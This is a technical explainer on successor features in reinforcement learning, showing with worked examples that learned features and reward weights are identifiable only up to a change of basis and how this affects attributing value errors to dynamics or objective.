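# Non-identifiability of the split between learned state features and reward weights

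## Successor features, reward weights and the question of where an error lies

Successor features are a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. An agent that uses them predicts its future reward by forecasting how much of certain features of the world it will encounter and multiplying that forecast by a list of weights, which give the reward per unit of each feature. Engineers can write the features by hand, but many systems learn them from data along with the weights. Different pairs of features and weights can then make identical predictions and fit the data equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. When such an agent misjudges a situation, it is unclear whether the error lies in the forecast or the weights, or even whether that question has an answer.

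### States, policies and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state after each action, a reward r(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

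V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Take a delivery robot that rolls from a hallway to a mailroom and from there to a dock, where it stays. The rewards are 0 in the hallway, 1 in the mailroom and 3 at the dock, and γ is one half. The dock is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which comes to 6. The mailroom is worth its own reward plus half the value of the dock, 1 + 3 = 4, and the hallway is worth half of that, 2. The shortcut in those last two sums is the Bellman equation,

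V(s) = r(s) + γ E[ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. It matters for learning, because an agent can improve its estimate for one state by nudging it towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has just reached. The name for this procedure is temporal difference learning.

### The successor representation

A table of values mixes two kinds of information, where the robot goes and what it earns there. If the dock starts to pay 5 instead of 3, all three values are out of date, although the robot's route has not changed at all. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a representation that keeps the two apart. His starting point was that an agent should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. For each pair of states the successor representation holds the expected discounted number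 of visits to the second from the first:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s′} ], starting from s,

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. From the hallway the robot's row of M is 1 for the hallway itself, ½ for the mailroom one step later, and ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½ for the dock. Multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding up gives 0 + ½ + 1½ = 2, the value found before. With the new reward of 5 at the dock, the same row gives 3 immediately, and the agent has nothing to relearn about its route.

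Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of this family of methods, set out where the convenience stops. A local change in reward reaches the value estimates at once, whereas a change in the transitions (a blocked corridor, say) alters many entries of M together. The entries also depend on the policy. In the review's grid example, the discounted number of visits to one particular state is 0.16 when the agent wanders at random and 0.66 when it takes the shortest path to the goal. So M describes the world and the agent's habits jointly, and "dynamics" in this literature nearly always means dynamics under some policy. (Carvalho and colleagues begin their sums at the next state and not at the present one, a difference of bookkeeping that changes nothing in the argument.)

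One can read the successor representation as a prediction of features, where each state's features are a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that state's own position and 0 everywhere else. The designer sets these features, so they are not learned. If the designer gives the third position to a robot's dock, an error in the third entry of the robot's forecast means that the robot is wrong about how much time it will spend at the dock.

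### Successor features

One entry per state is hopeless when the states are camera images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the one-hot vector with an arbitrary vector of d features, φ(s), and assumed that reward is linear in them:

r(s) = φ(s)·w,

where w is a vector of d reward weights. They attached features to whole transitions and worked with the value of an action in a state, but the version with states alone shows the same structure. Putting the assumption into the definition of value gives

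V(s) = E[ φ(s₀)·w + γ φ(s₁)·w + γ² φ(s₂)·w + … ]
= E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]·w
= ψ(s)·w.

The middle step works because w is the same at every moment and so comes out of the expectation. The vector ψ(s), the expected discounted sum of future features, holds the successor features of s. It obeys a Bellman equation of its own,

ψ(s) = φ(s) + γ E[ ψ(s′) ],

in which each feature takes the place that reward had before. Any algorithm that can learn values can therefore learn ψ, one feature at a time.

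Suppose the robot's two features are "there is a parcel shelf here" and "there is a charger here". The hallway has features (0, 0), the mailroom (1, 0) and the dock (1, 1), and weights of (1, 2) reproduce the three rewards. The successor features of the hallway are (1, ½). The shelf entry is ½ from the mailroom plus ½ from the dock, and the charger entry is ½ from the dock. Their product with the weights is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the hallway's value.

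The linear assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because one of the features could be the reward itself. Barreto and colleagues had in mind families of tasks that share an environment but have different reward functions. For example, an animal that is thirsty in the morning and hungry at noon keeps its φ and changes its w. For a new task, the agent fits a new w to observed rewards by ordinary regression and can then evaluate every stored policy without further experience. Much of the method's appeal comes from their conclusion that ψ captures the dynamics and w captures the rewards, so when one of them changes, the agent only has to relearn that module. They also briefly mentioned a second interpretation of w, in which a weight expresses how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is. Availability seems to be a fact about the environment, so the division between the two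 factors was somewhat unclear from the start.

### Learning the features along with the weights

Designers have written the features φ by hand in most work, though learned ones may be better, according to Carvalho and colleagues. Barreto and colleagues tested both kinds in a simulated building of four rooms, where an agent picked up objects of three classes on the way to a goal. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. One version of the agent received features that predict reward exactly, and other versions learned their features from data gathered in the first 20 tasks. All of them earned on average more than twice the return of a rival method that reuses old policies, so an agent can evidently do well with features that nobody chose and that may have no name. The versions with learned features also seemed to reach good performance sooner than the version with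 exact ones. Barreto and colleagues suggested that this might be because learned features are active over most of the space and so give a denser training signal.

In the same year Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, built an agent that finds its way through mazes, in simulation and on a real robot. They wanted to avoid a defect of deep Q-networks, neural networks that output the value of each action directly: such a network must pick up information both about what follows what and about what brings reward, but nobody can assume that it keeps the two clearly apart. In their agent one network turns recent camera images into φ, a second turns φ into ψ, and a weight vector turns φ into reward. Training alternates between two errors. The error for the features and the weights is

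(r(s) − φ(s)·w)² + (s − d(φ(s)))²,

averaged over stored experience, where d is a decoder, a third network that tries to reconstruct the images from the features alone. The other error measures how far ψ is from satisfying its Bellman equation.

The decoder forces φ to keep information about the maze beyond the reward. With a single task and no decoder, one feature equal to the reward would bring the first term to zero, and φ could discard everything else. But reconstruction does little to settle the coordinates φ uses, because training adjusts the decoder too, and a flexible decoder can learn to undo a linear mixing of the features. Zhang and colleagues made use of such mixing. When the maze changed and the features changed with it, they trained linear maps from the current features back to those of each earlier task, so that the old weight vectors still worked.

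Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, followed the multi-task method of Barreto and colleagues in a similar four-room environment. A matrix H maps 226 numbers, the observations before and after a step, to h features, where h is 4 or 8. Each of the first 20 tasks has its own weight vector. Gradient descent adjusts H and all 20 weight vectors together to reduce the squared error of the predicted reward. A sigmoid function squeezes each feature into the range from 0 to 1, so the map is not strictly linear, and this limits which remixings of the features the model can express.

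The fit targets only reward, and no term in it refers to the features that the designers used to build the environment, which were five binary indicators for colour, shape and reaching the goal. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda trained a new H from random starting values in each of ten runs, so the third feature in one run has no particular reason to match the third feature in another. They got better performance with four features than with eight. They also warned that if the agent kept learning features while it collected policies, the successor features stored for older tasks would become useless for newer ones, because a stored ψ is useful only with the φ that it sums, and φ would have changed in the meantime.

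### Forward-backward representations

A more recent approach learns its features without any reward. It starts from the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous spaces: for a given policy and starting point, it assigns to every region of the state space the expected discounted time that the agent will spend there. This quantity needs no features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed to approximate it by a product of two learned functions. Writing m(s, s′) for the density of the successor measure relative to the distribution of the training data, the approximation is

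m(s, s′) ≈ F(s, z)·B(s′),

where F and B both output vectors of d numbers and z is a vector that labels the policy. (The original definition uses pairs of a state and an action in place of states.) F is the forward representation and describes the future of a state, while B, the backward representation, describes the ways to reach one. In a finite environment this amounts to factorising a large matrix into two thin ones. With enough dimensions the factorisation can be exact, and with fewer it is an approximation of rank d.

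Reward comes in only after training. The agent computes z as the average of r(s)B(s) over the data and follows the policy with that label, whose value is F(s, z)·z. The shape is familiar, with F in the place of ψ and z in the place of w. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, made the correspondence precise: if the factorisation is exact, F gives the successor features of

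φ(s) = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹ B(s),

with the expectation over the training data. If one then regresses a reward function on these features, the coefficients come out as E[rB], which is z again. Here too the training criterion constrains a product. Touati and Ollivier remarked that F and B are not separately identifiable and added a penalty that normalises B, and the later paper gives the simplest case, in which one scales F up and B down and the product stays as it was.

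### Which factor went wrong?

Suppose the robot moves to a second building with the same floor plan. It predicts a value of 2 in the hallway, but the return is 0. One possible explanation is that the mailroom door has no handle and the robot never leaves the hallway. Its true successor features are then (0, 0) instead of (1, ½), and its reward weights were correct. Another is that every door opens, but the charger in this building gives a reward of −2 instead of 2. The true weights are then (1, −2), the predicted successor features were correct, and the return is 1 + ½ × (−2) = 0.

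With hats for the agent's estimates, the error in value splits as

ψ̂·ŵ − ψ·w = (ψ̂ − ψ)·w + ψ̂·(ŵ − w).

The first term on the right is the part of the error due to the forecast of the future, and the second is the part due to the valuation. The terms are 2 and 0 with the faulty door, and 0 and 2 with the costly charger. If both factors are wrong, the split is still not unique, because the product of the two errors, (ψ̂ − ψ)·(ŵ − w), can be assigned to either term. The return alone does not distinguish the two buildings, but an engineer can do so by following the robot and counting shelves and chargers.

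It shows where the error lies because "shelf" and "charger" have meanings that don't depend on the robot's predictions. The entries of a learned φ, however, are network outputs, and compensating changes to φ and w can leave every predicted reward and value unchanged. There is then no obvious vector ψ to subtract from ψ̂.

Where the error lies still matters in practice. If the forecast failed, the agent needs more experience of how the new building works. If the valuation failed, it needs new reward data, which often takes fewer resources to use. The question also bears on a claim people make about trained agents in unfamiliar surroundings, that an agent's knowledge of the world generalised but its learned objective did not. Such an agent still steers skilfully around obstacles but heads for the wrong object, and it can do more damage than an agent that is lost. In terms of successor features,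 the claim is that ψ̂ was right and ŵ was wrong, which makes sense only if each factor has its own error.

The technical literature contains four views on this question, most of them implicit in what people prove or build. The first is that attributing an error to the features or the weights means nothing until someone fixes a basis, that is, a choice of coordinates for the features. The second is that one should compare functions, such as the predicted reward of each state, rather than vectors, because the functions are the same in every basis. The third is that normalising the features, for instance by requiring them to be uncorrelated and of unit size on a stated set of data, fixes the basis well enough. The fourth relies on variation across tasks. If an agent must explain many sufficiently different reward functions with one set of features, perhaps only one set will work, apart from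 the order and scale of its members.

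## The view that no attribution is meaningful until a basis is fixed

An engineer can say that an agent's features are right and its weights are wrong only by comparing them with a correct pair of features and weights. There are infinitely many correct pairs, and whether the features or the weights look wrong depends on which pair the engineer picks.

The delivery robot's features record shelves and chargers, and its weights are (1, 2). Suppose a programmer replaces the two features with their sum and their difference. The mailroom's features change from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the dock's from (1, 1) to (2, 0). With weights of (1.5, −0.5), the rewards are still 1 and 3. The hallway's successor features change from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5), and its value is still 2 (2.25 − 0.25). In the building where the charger gives −2, the true weights are (1, −2) in the old coordinates and (−0.5, 1.5) in the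 new ones. The robot therefore has only the second weight wrong in the old coordinates but both wrong in the new ones, although neither its predictions nor the building has changed.

### What a change of basis preserves

The programmer's rewrite is an example of a change of basis. Let C be any d × d matrix that has an inverse, and replace

φ by Cφ, ψ by Cψ, and w by C⁻ᵀw,

where C⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of C (the transpose is the matrix with rows and columns exchanged). In the simplest case C multiplies one feature by 10 and C⁻ᵀ divides its weight by 10. The predicted reward stays the same because the two matrices cancel:

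(Cφ(s))·(C⁻ᵀw) = φ(s)ᵀ Cᵀ C⁻ᵀ w = φ(s)·w.

The same line with ψ in place of φ shows that the value stays the same.

One also has to check that Cψ is a real forecast of the new features, and not just a vector that happens to give the right product. Multiplying the Bellman equation for ψ by C gives

Cψ(s) = Cφ(s) + γ E[ Cψ(s′) ].

C is the same in every state, so it passes through the expectation, and the result is the Bellman equation for the successor features of Cφ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the matrix form Ψ = (I − γT)⁻¹Φ, which makes this easy to see. Here Φ and Ψ have one row per state, and T holds the transition probabilities under the policy. The dynamics multiply Φ from the left and mix its rows, while a change of basis multiplies Φ from the right and mixes its columns, so the two operations can be applied in either order.

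Behaviour does not change either. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a)·w, and these values are the same as before. The agents that Barreto and colleagues built pick the action that scores highest under any of their stored policies, and that choice also stays the same as long as the same C applies to every stored ψ. So nobody can tell which basis an agent uses from its actions, rewards or values.

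The squared error of the predicted reward is the same in every basis, but the squared error of ψ is not. Let δ = φ(s) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s) be the amount by which ψ misses its Bellman equation on some transition. A change of basis C turns δ into Cδ, which is zero if δ is zero but can otherwise have any positive length. Shrinking every feature to a tenth of its size and multiplying the weights by ten cuts the squared error of ψ by a factor of 100 without improving any prediction. A system that let this error shape its features could therefore drift towards small features. Training always ends in some particular basis, but which one depends heavily on the random starting values and the learning rates, which are not facts about the world.

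### The same freedom in forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier proved the corresponding result for their forward-backward representation, as Remark 7 of their paper. It takes one more step, because the vector z has two jobs there. It multiplies F to give a value, as reward weights do, and it is also an input to F, where it labels the policy whose future F predicts. For an invertible C, the remark defines

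B′(s, a) = C B(s, a),
F′(s, a, z) = C⁻ᵀ F(s, a, C⁻¹z).

A reward function r now gets the label z′ = E[rB′] = Cz. When F′ receives this label, it first applies C⁻¹ and recovers the old z, so it looks up the old policy. The value is then

F′(s, a, z′)·z′ = (C⁻ᵀF(s, a, z))·(Cz) = F(s, a, z)·z,

and the policy is the same too.

The C⁻¹ inside F is easy to forget. Suppose that z = (1, 0) labels a policy that seeks shelves, z = (0, 1) labels one that seeks chargers, and C exchanges the two coordinates. The task of finding shelves now has the label (0, 1). Without the C⁻¹, F′ would use this label as though it were in the old basis and return the forecast for the policy that seeks chargers, with its entries exchanged. The changes to the features and weights would still cancel, but the agent would seek chargers instead of shelves. So when the weights also select the behaviour, a change of basis must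 be applied to every part of the system that uses them.

According to Touati and Ollivier, exact solutions are never unique. They use this freedom to choose C so that the components of B are orthonormal (uncorrelated and of unit size on the training data), and they note that one can still rotate z afterwards. Their appendix also contains a less obvious ambiguity. Once training has converged, one can treat (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹B as the features, with F as their successor features and z as the reward weights, as before. One can also treat B itself as the features, with E[BBᵀ]F as the successor features and (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹z as the reward weights. Both descriptions fit the same trained networks and give the same values, so either z or (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹z is a correct answer to what the agent's reward weights are.

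### How much the data leave open

More data might remove the freedom to choose a basis. Suppose an agent has to explain the rewards of K tasks in n states with one set of d features. The rewards form a table R, with a row for each state and a column for each task. Then R = ΦW, where the rows of Φ are the states' features and the columns of W are the tasks' weight vectors. Assume that the features are linearly independent, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, and that the weight vectors span all d dimensions.

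Now let Φ′W′ be any other way to write the same table R with d features. Under the two assumptions, R has rank d, so its columns span a d-dimensional space. Every column of R is a combination of the d columns of Φ, so the columns of Φ must span exactly that space, and the same holds for Φ′. Therefore Φ′ = ΦCᵀ for some invertible C. Substituting this into ΦW = Φ′W′ gives ΦW = ΦCᵀW′. Because the columns of Φ are independent, cancelling Φ gives W′ = C⁻ᵀW. For each state and task, this means φ′ = Cφ and w′ = C⁻ᵀw.

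So the factorisations of the reward table are exactly the changes of basis. C has d² entries and only has to be invertible, so there are d² free numbers. In the robot example, with three states, two tasks and two features, 6 feature values and 4 weights have to match 6 rewards, which leaves 4 numbers free. In Touati and Ollivier's navigation experiments, d was about 100, which would leave about 10,000 free.

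Once the weights span the space, adding tasks does not help identify the features, because each new task adds a column of rewards and a new weight vector to fit it. With fewer tasks, the features are even less constrained. Records of returns do not help either. A policy's values are (I − γT)⁻¹R, so the reward table and the dynamics determine them, whichever factorisation the agent uses. Identifying one set of features from varied tasks therefore requires further assumptions about the features or the weights.

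The proof's assumptions are ordinary. In the four-room building of Barreto and colleagues, each task has random rewards between −1 and 1 for three object classes and a fixed reward of 1 for the goal. The correct weight vectors have four entries, and 20 random tasks span all four dimensions with probability one. An agent with four learned features would have 16 free numbers, minus whatever freedom the sigmoid in its feature network removes. An agent with eight features would have more freedom than the proof describes, because the table has only rank 4 and the surplus features can take any values, provided the weights compensate.

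In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) studied Contrastive Successor Features, a method in which an agent practises without any external reward. The agent draws a random vector z, called a skill, and earns (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z for moving from observation o to observation o′, so the reward is high when the features change in the direction of z. The skills take the place of the reward weights. Reizinger and colleagues reached the same boundary, proving that the learned features equal the true state s of the environment up to one linear map A, so that φ(o) = As. The proof assumes that the skills span the space, the observations lose no information about the state, state changes follow a particular distribution around each skill, and training reaches the global optimum.

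They tested this on simulated robots, where the true state is available. They fitted the best linear map between the learned features and the true state and reported how much of the variance it explained. The fit was strong when the agents received the state directly. When one agent received camera images, the fit was still good for the features but only moderate for their changes between steps. A small fixed set of skills gave a worse fit, as expected if the skills must span the space. All the assumptions are demanding, and Reizinger and colleagues say it is open whether similar results hold more widely. But even a perfect score would not identify the basis, because the test fits the best linear map before scoring.

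### One error, three verdicts

A two-state example shows how the freedom to choose a basis affects an attribution. State A leads to state B, and B leads to itself. The discount factor is ½. The true features are one-hot, so A has features (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and the true weights are w = (1, 2). Starting in A, the agent spends one discounted step in A and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 in B, so the successor features of A are ψ(A) = (1, 1) and its value is V(A) = 1 + 2 = 3.

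An agent has learned ŵ = (1, 1), ψ̂(A) = (1, 1.5) and ψ̂(B) = (0, 2). It predicts V̂(A) = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is 0.5 too low. Read in the one-hot basis, its forecast has too much time in B and its weight for B is too small. The error splits into three parts:

- (ψ̂ − ψ)·w = (0, 0.5)·(1, 2) = +1, from the forecast alone,
- ψ·(ŵ − w) = (1, 1)·(0, −1) = −1, from the weights alone,
- (ψ̂ − ψ)·(ŵ − w) = (0, 0.5)·(0, −1) = −0.5, from the interaction of the two.

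They add up to −0.5. An engineer might report that the agent has two faults of equal size which nearly hide each other.

Multiplying the agent's second feature by a number c and dividing its weight by c leaves every reward and value that the agent predicts unchanged. The agent's forecast becomes ψ̂(A) = (1, 1.5c), and its weights become ŵ = (1, 1/c). The engineer, who does not know about c, still compares them with (1, 1) and (1, 2).

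| c | ψ̂(A) | ŵ | Forecast ("dynamics") | Weights ("objective") | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1) | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | (1, 0.75) | (1, 2) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The whole error appears to lie in the objective when c = 2/3, because the forecast then matches the truth exactly, and in the dynamics when c = ½, because the weights then match exactly. In general, the three parts are 3c − 2, 1/c − 2 and 3.5 − 3c − 1/c. They always sum to −0.5, but each can be arbitrarily large. With c = 0.1, for instance, they are −1.7, +8 and −6.8.

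The rows don't match however the interaction is divided. Giving half of it to each side, for example, changes the first row to +0.75 and −1.25 but leaves the other two unchanged.

The engineer could have caught the discrepancy by looking at φ̂(B). With c = 2/3, the agent's second feature has the value 2/3 in state B, where a true indicator of B would have the value 1. Correcting for this is easy in this world because there is a known reference feature and only one number to correct, but making the correction means using the reference to fix a basis. If the features come from a network that reads camera images, there may be no list of true features to consult, and the engineer would have d² numbers to correct instead of one.

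### Distances between weight vectors

Splitting an error is not the only calculation that depends on the basis. Any length or distance computed from the coordinates of φ, ψ or w has the same defect, and such distances are common in the literature on transfer, the reuse of earlier learning on new tasks. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on how much an agent loses when it tackles a new task i with policies that were optimal for earlier tasks j:

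loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min_j ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + ε ).

Here φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the weights of the two tasks, and ε is the largest error in the agent's value estimates. The bound formalizes the sensible idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one.

Take γ = ½, ε = 0, the two one-hot features from before, an old task with weights (1, 1) and a new one with weights (1, 2). The longest feature vector has length 1, the weights are 1 apart, and the bound is 4. Multiply the second feature by ½ and its weights by 2. The longest feature vector still has length 1, because state A has not changed, but the weights are now 2 apart and the bound is 8. With a factor of one tenth it is 40. (The two-state world offers no choice of action, so the true loss is zero, but the same arithmetic applies to any world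 with these features and tasks.)

All of these bounds are true. In the proof, Barreto and colleagues first bound the loss by the greatest difference between the two reward functions in any state, which here is 1 in every basis. In the last step, they replace this difference with a product of two lengths, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The bound depends on the basis only because of this step, and a bad basis makes it looser. They remark that the link between distance and performance depends on the features, and they leave open how to choose features so that nearby tasks have similar policies.

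A loose bound is fairly harmless, but Barreto and colleagues also suggest that an agent with limited memory could use these distances to decide which stored successor features to replace, choosing those whose weights are closest to the new task's. Suppose the memory holds the tasks (1, 1) and (2.5, 2) and the new task is (1, 2). The distances are 1 and 1.5, so the agent overwrites what it stored for (1, 1). The change of basis with c = ½ doubles each second weight, so the stored tasks become (1, 2) and (2.5, 4) and the new one becomes (1, 4). The distances are now 2 and 1.5, and the agent overwrites the other entry. Two agents that agreed on every reward and value would then store different policies and could start to act differently, so a change of basis is only sure to preserve behaviour if none of the agent's internal rules depend on the coordinates.

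This argument does not count against norms of weights when the features come from outside the agent. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) contains a guarantee for features that the learner observes, such as sensor signals or costs. From a single trajectory, the learner estimates successor features accurately enough for all reward weights whose absolute values sum to at most a given bound, so one can choose the weights after collecting the data. This guarantee also depends on the units, and recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres would change it. But the units are public, so a weight of 2 per metre means the same to every reader.

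### Swapping parts between agents

One way to test for the source of a value error is to combine ψ from one agent with w from another and see whether the prediction improves, much as a mechanic might replace a suspect part with the same part from another machine. This test seems to avoid the need to compare ψ with a true ψ, which nobody has.

The two-state world shows how this goes wrong. Let agent P have c = 2/3 and agent Q have c = ½. They make identical predictions, and both give A a value of 2.5. Combining P's forecast with Q's weights gives A a value of (1, 1)·(1, 2) = 3, which is exactly right. But the same hybrid gives B a value of (0, 4/3)·(1, 2) = 2.67, when the true value is 4, so its success in A does not show that P had sound dynamics and Q a sound objective. The opposite hybrid, Q's forecast with P's weights, gives A a value of 2.125, which is worse than either agent alone. Because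 the two agents make the same predictions, the swap cannot reveal a difference in what they learned. The hybrids' values differ from the agents' only because each combines a forecast and weights with mismatched scales.

In general, if the second agent's features are φ′ = Cφ, then combining its ψ′ with the first agent's w gives ψ·(Cᵀw) instead of ψ·w. The hybrid behaves as if the reward weights were Cᵀw, which could describe any task. To make the swap meaningful, one must estimate C by comparing the two sets of features on the same states, then convert the weights with the inverse transpose of C. P's second feature is 4/3 as large as Q's, so Q's weight of 2 becomes 2 ÷ 4/3 = 1.5, which is P's own weight. The repaired hybrid predicts 2.5, as P and Q do. Zhang and colleagues needed such a conversion even within one agent, between mazes, and the ten separate runs of Reinke and Alameda-Pineda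 would need one before anyone could exchange their parts.

The best measurements of how much a careless swap hurts performance come from a slightly different kind of agent. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) split trained networks into an encoder, which turns images into a vector, and a controller, which turns the vector into actions. They then joined encoders and controllers from different agents to drive a simulated racing car. When both agents had trained on the same task with the same green background and differed only in the random seed, the combined agent scored 175 on average, with a standard deviation of 304. They then fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) between the two encoders' outputs, using pairs of images that show the same situation. With this map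 and no further training, the average score rose to 822, with a standard deviation of 62. They describe results of this kind as comparable to those of agents whose encoder and controller were trained together.

An encoder and a controller differ from ψ and w because the controller is a nonlinear network. The theorem about changes of basis therefore doesn't apply to it directly, which makes the affine map's success more impressive. But in a second game, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the aligned hybrids did much worse than intact agents, though better than unaligned hybrids. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight misalignment is enough to cause a crash there. So a linear map may account for most of the difference between two training runs in one environment and miss something important in another.

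*R3L* (2024) avoids the need for a map between agents by describing each image by its relation to a fixed set of reference images, so that different encoders produce vectors in a shared space. The controllers have to train on these relative descriptions from the start. In the racing game with two green-background agents, this approach scored 781. Whether engineers align the agents after training or give them a shared frame from the start, they have to supply information that the agents' rewards and values do not contain, such as a list of situations that count as the same.

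### How far the conclusion reaches

If an agent learns both its features and its weights, and the only evidence is the rewards and values it predicts, the strongest conclusion one can draw is that "the forecast was right and the weights were wrong" has no truth value as a statement about the agent's vectors. It is true of the agent with c = 2/3 and false of the agent with c = ½, but the two make the same predictions. A claim that the agent's knowledge of the world generalised while its objective did not would also lack a truth value if it rested on these vectors. None of the papers above puts it this way, but the conclusion seems to follow from the algebra.

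Successor features remain useful for transfer under this view. When the rewards change, an agent can still keep ψ and relearn only w, as long as it uses the same basis, whichever it is, from one task to the next. Hand-written features are also unaffected, because the designer has fixed their meanings.

More importantly, the argument applies only to comparisons of coordinates. In the table above, the weights seem perfect when c = ½, and the split assigns no error to the objective. But that agent's second feature has the value ½ in state B, so it predicts a reward of ½ × 2 = 1 there instead of the true 2. The predicted reward is also 1 in the other two rows. No choice of c changes this error, and we can state it without mentioning a basis. The split failed to show it because the engineer rescaled the agent's vectors but not the true ones. If the true features and weights undergo the same change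 of basis as the learned ones, all three parts of the error stay the same.

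## The view that functions can be compared without a basis

The agent predicts a reward of 1 in state B instead of 2, and an engineer can find this mistake by comparing predicted rewards with observed ones. The view that functions can be compared without a basis holds that every attribution should work this way. The agent may use any coordinates internally, but each state has only one predicted reward and one predicted value, and these are enough to divide a value error between the forecast and the reward. The result doesn't depend on the basis, but it does depend on whether the engineer corrects the forecast or the reward first.

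### Quantities that no change of basis alters

The following stay the same under every change of basis:

- The learned reward, r̂(s) = φ̂(s)·ŵ. The agents with c = 1 and c = ½ both predict a reward of 1 in A and 1 in B.
- The learned value, V̂(s) = ψ̂(s)·ŵ, which is 2.5 in A and 2 in B.
- The span of the features, which is the set of all reward functions that some choice of weights can express. If the weights u express a function with the features φ̂, then C⁻ᵀu express it with Cφ̂.
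- Whether ψ̂ satisfies its Bellman equation in a given state. For c = 1 the equation holds in B, because (0, 1) + ½(0, 2) = (0, 2). It fails in A, because (1, 0) + ½(0, 2) = (1, 1) and ψ̂(A) is (1, 1.5). No other value of c can make it hold in A or fail in B.

The size of δ, the error in ψ̂'s Bellman equation in A, depends on the basis, as the previous section showed for the squared error of ψ, but the product δ·ŵ is the same in every basis. With c = 1, δ = (0, −0.5) and δ·ŵ = −0.5. With c = ½, δ = (0, −0.25) and ŵ = (1, 2), so δ·ŵ is again −0.5.

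One more basis-free object will be useful. Let g be any reward function in the span. If the features are linearly independent, exactly one weight vector u gives φ̂·u = g, and the agent's forecast then implies a value of ψ̂·u for g. Write this value as V̂[g], and write V[g] for the value that g really has under the agent's policy. A change of basis turns u into C⁻ᵀu and leaves V̂[g] as it was. In the two-state world,

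V̂[g](A) = g(A) + 1.5 g(B), and V[g](A) = g(A) + g(B).

So one can describe the forecast's error without mentioning features. Starting in A, the agent expects 1.5 discounted visits to B, and the true number is 1. This works because two independent features span every reward function in a world of two states. With 100 features and a million states, V̂[g] is defined only for a 100-dimensional set of reward functions, and it generally doesn't determine how often the agent expects to visit any one state.

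### Splitting the error with functions

The learned reward r̂ has a true value too, V[r̂], which is what the agent would collect on its real path if r̂ were the real reward. Subtracting and adding it splits the value error in two:

V̂ − V = (V̂ − V[r̂]) + (V[r̂] − V).

The prediction error, V̂ − V[r̂], is what the agent expects to collect minus what it does collect, both measured by r̂. The reward error, V[r̂] − V, is the learned reward minus the true reward along the real path. In the two-state world r̂ is 1 everywhere, and the agent spends one discounted step in A and one in B, so V[r̂](A) = 2. The prediction error is 2.5 − 2 = +0.5 and the reward error is 2 − 3 = −1. The calculation doesn't involve c, so all three rows of the previous section's table now give the same result.

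In terms of vectors, the improvement comes from a reference that changes with the agent's features. If ψ*(s) is the true expected discounted sum of the agent's own features φ̂, the prediction error is (ψ̂ − ψ*)·ŵ, and a change of basis multiplies ψ̂ and ψ* by the same matrix. For example, when c = ½, ψ̂(A) is (1, 0.75), ψ*(A) is (1, 0.5) and ŵ is (1, 2), so the error is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, as before.

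The split also shows in which states the faults lie. With M(s, s′) for the expected discounted visits to s′ from s, and δ averaged over the possible next states, the Bellman equation gives

V̂(s) − V[r̂](s) = −Σ M(s, s′) δ(s′)·ŵ,
V[r̂](s) − V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) (r̂(s′) − r(s′)),

where both sums run over all states s′. From A, the whole prediction error comes from A itself, where δ·ŵ is −0.5, and the whole reward error comes from B, where the learned reward is 1 too low. From B, the prediction error is 0 and the reward error is −2.

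With this approach, an engineer could classify the error of the delivery robot from the first section even if the robot's features were unlabelled network outputs. With the faulty door, V[r̂] is 0, so the full error of 2 is prediction error. With the costly charger, V[r̂] is 2, so the full error of 2 is reward error.

The reward error is an error in the product φ̂·ŵ, and the split does not divide it any further. Whether the reward in B is too low because the feature is too small or because the weight is too small has no basis-free answer. One can say that new weights alone would correct it, because the true reward lies in the span. (If it lay outside, no weights could correct it completely.)

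### The order of the corrections

The split above corrects the forecast first and the reward afterwards. Another engineer might start with the reward. She keeps ψ̂ and refits the weights until the predicted rewards are 1 and 2, as they should be. The agent's value for A is then V̂[r](A) = 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. Together the two engineers have four values for state A, all of them basis-free:

| | Learned reward r̂ | True reward r |
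|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast | 2.5 | 4 |
| True dynamics | 2 | 3 |

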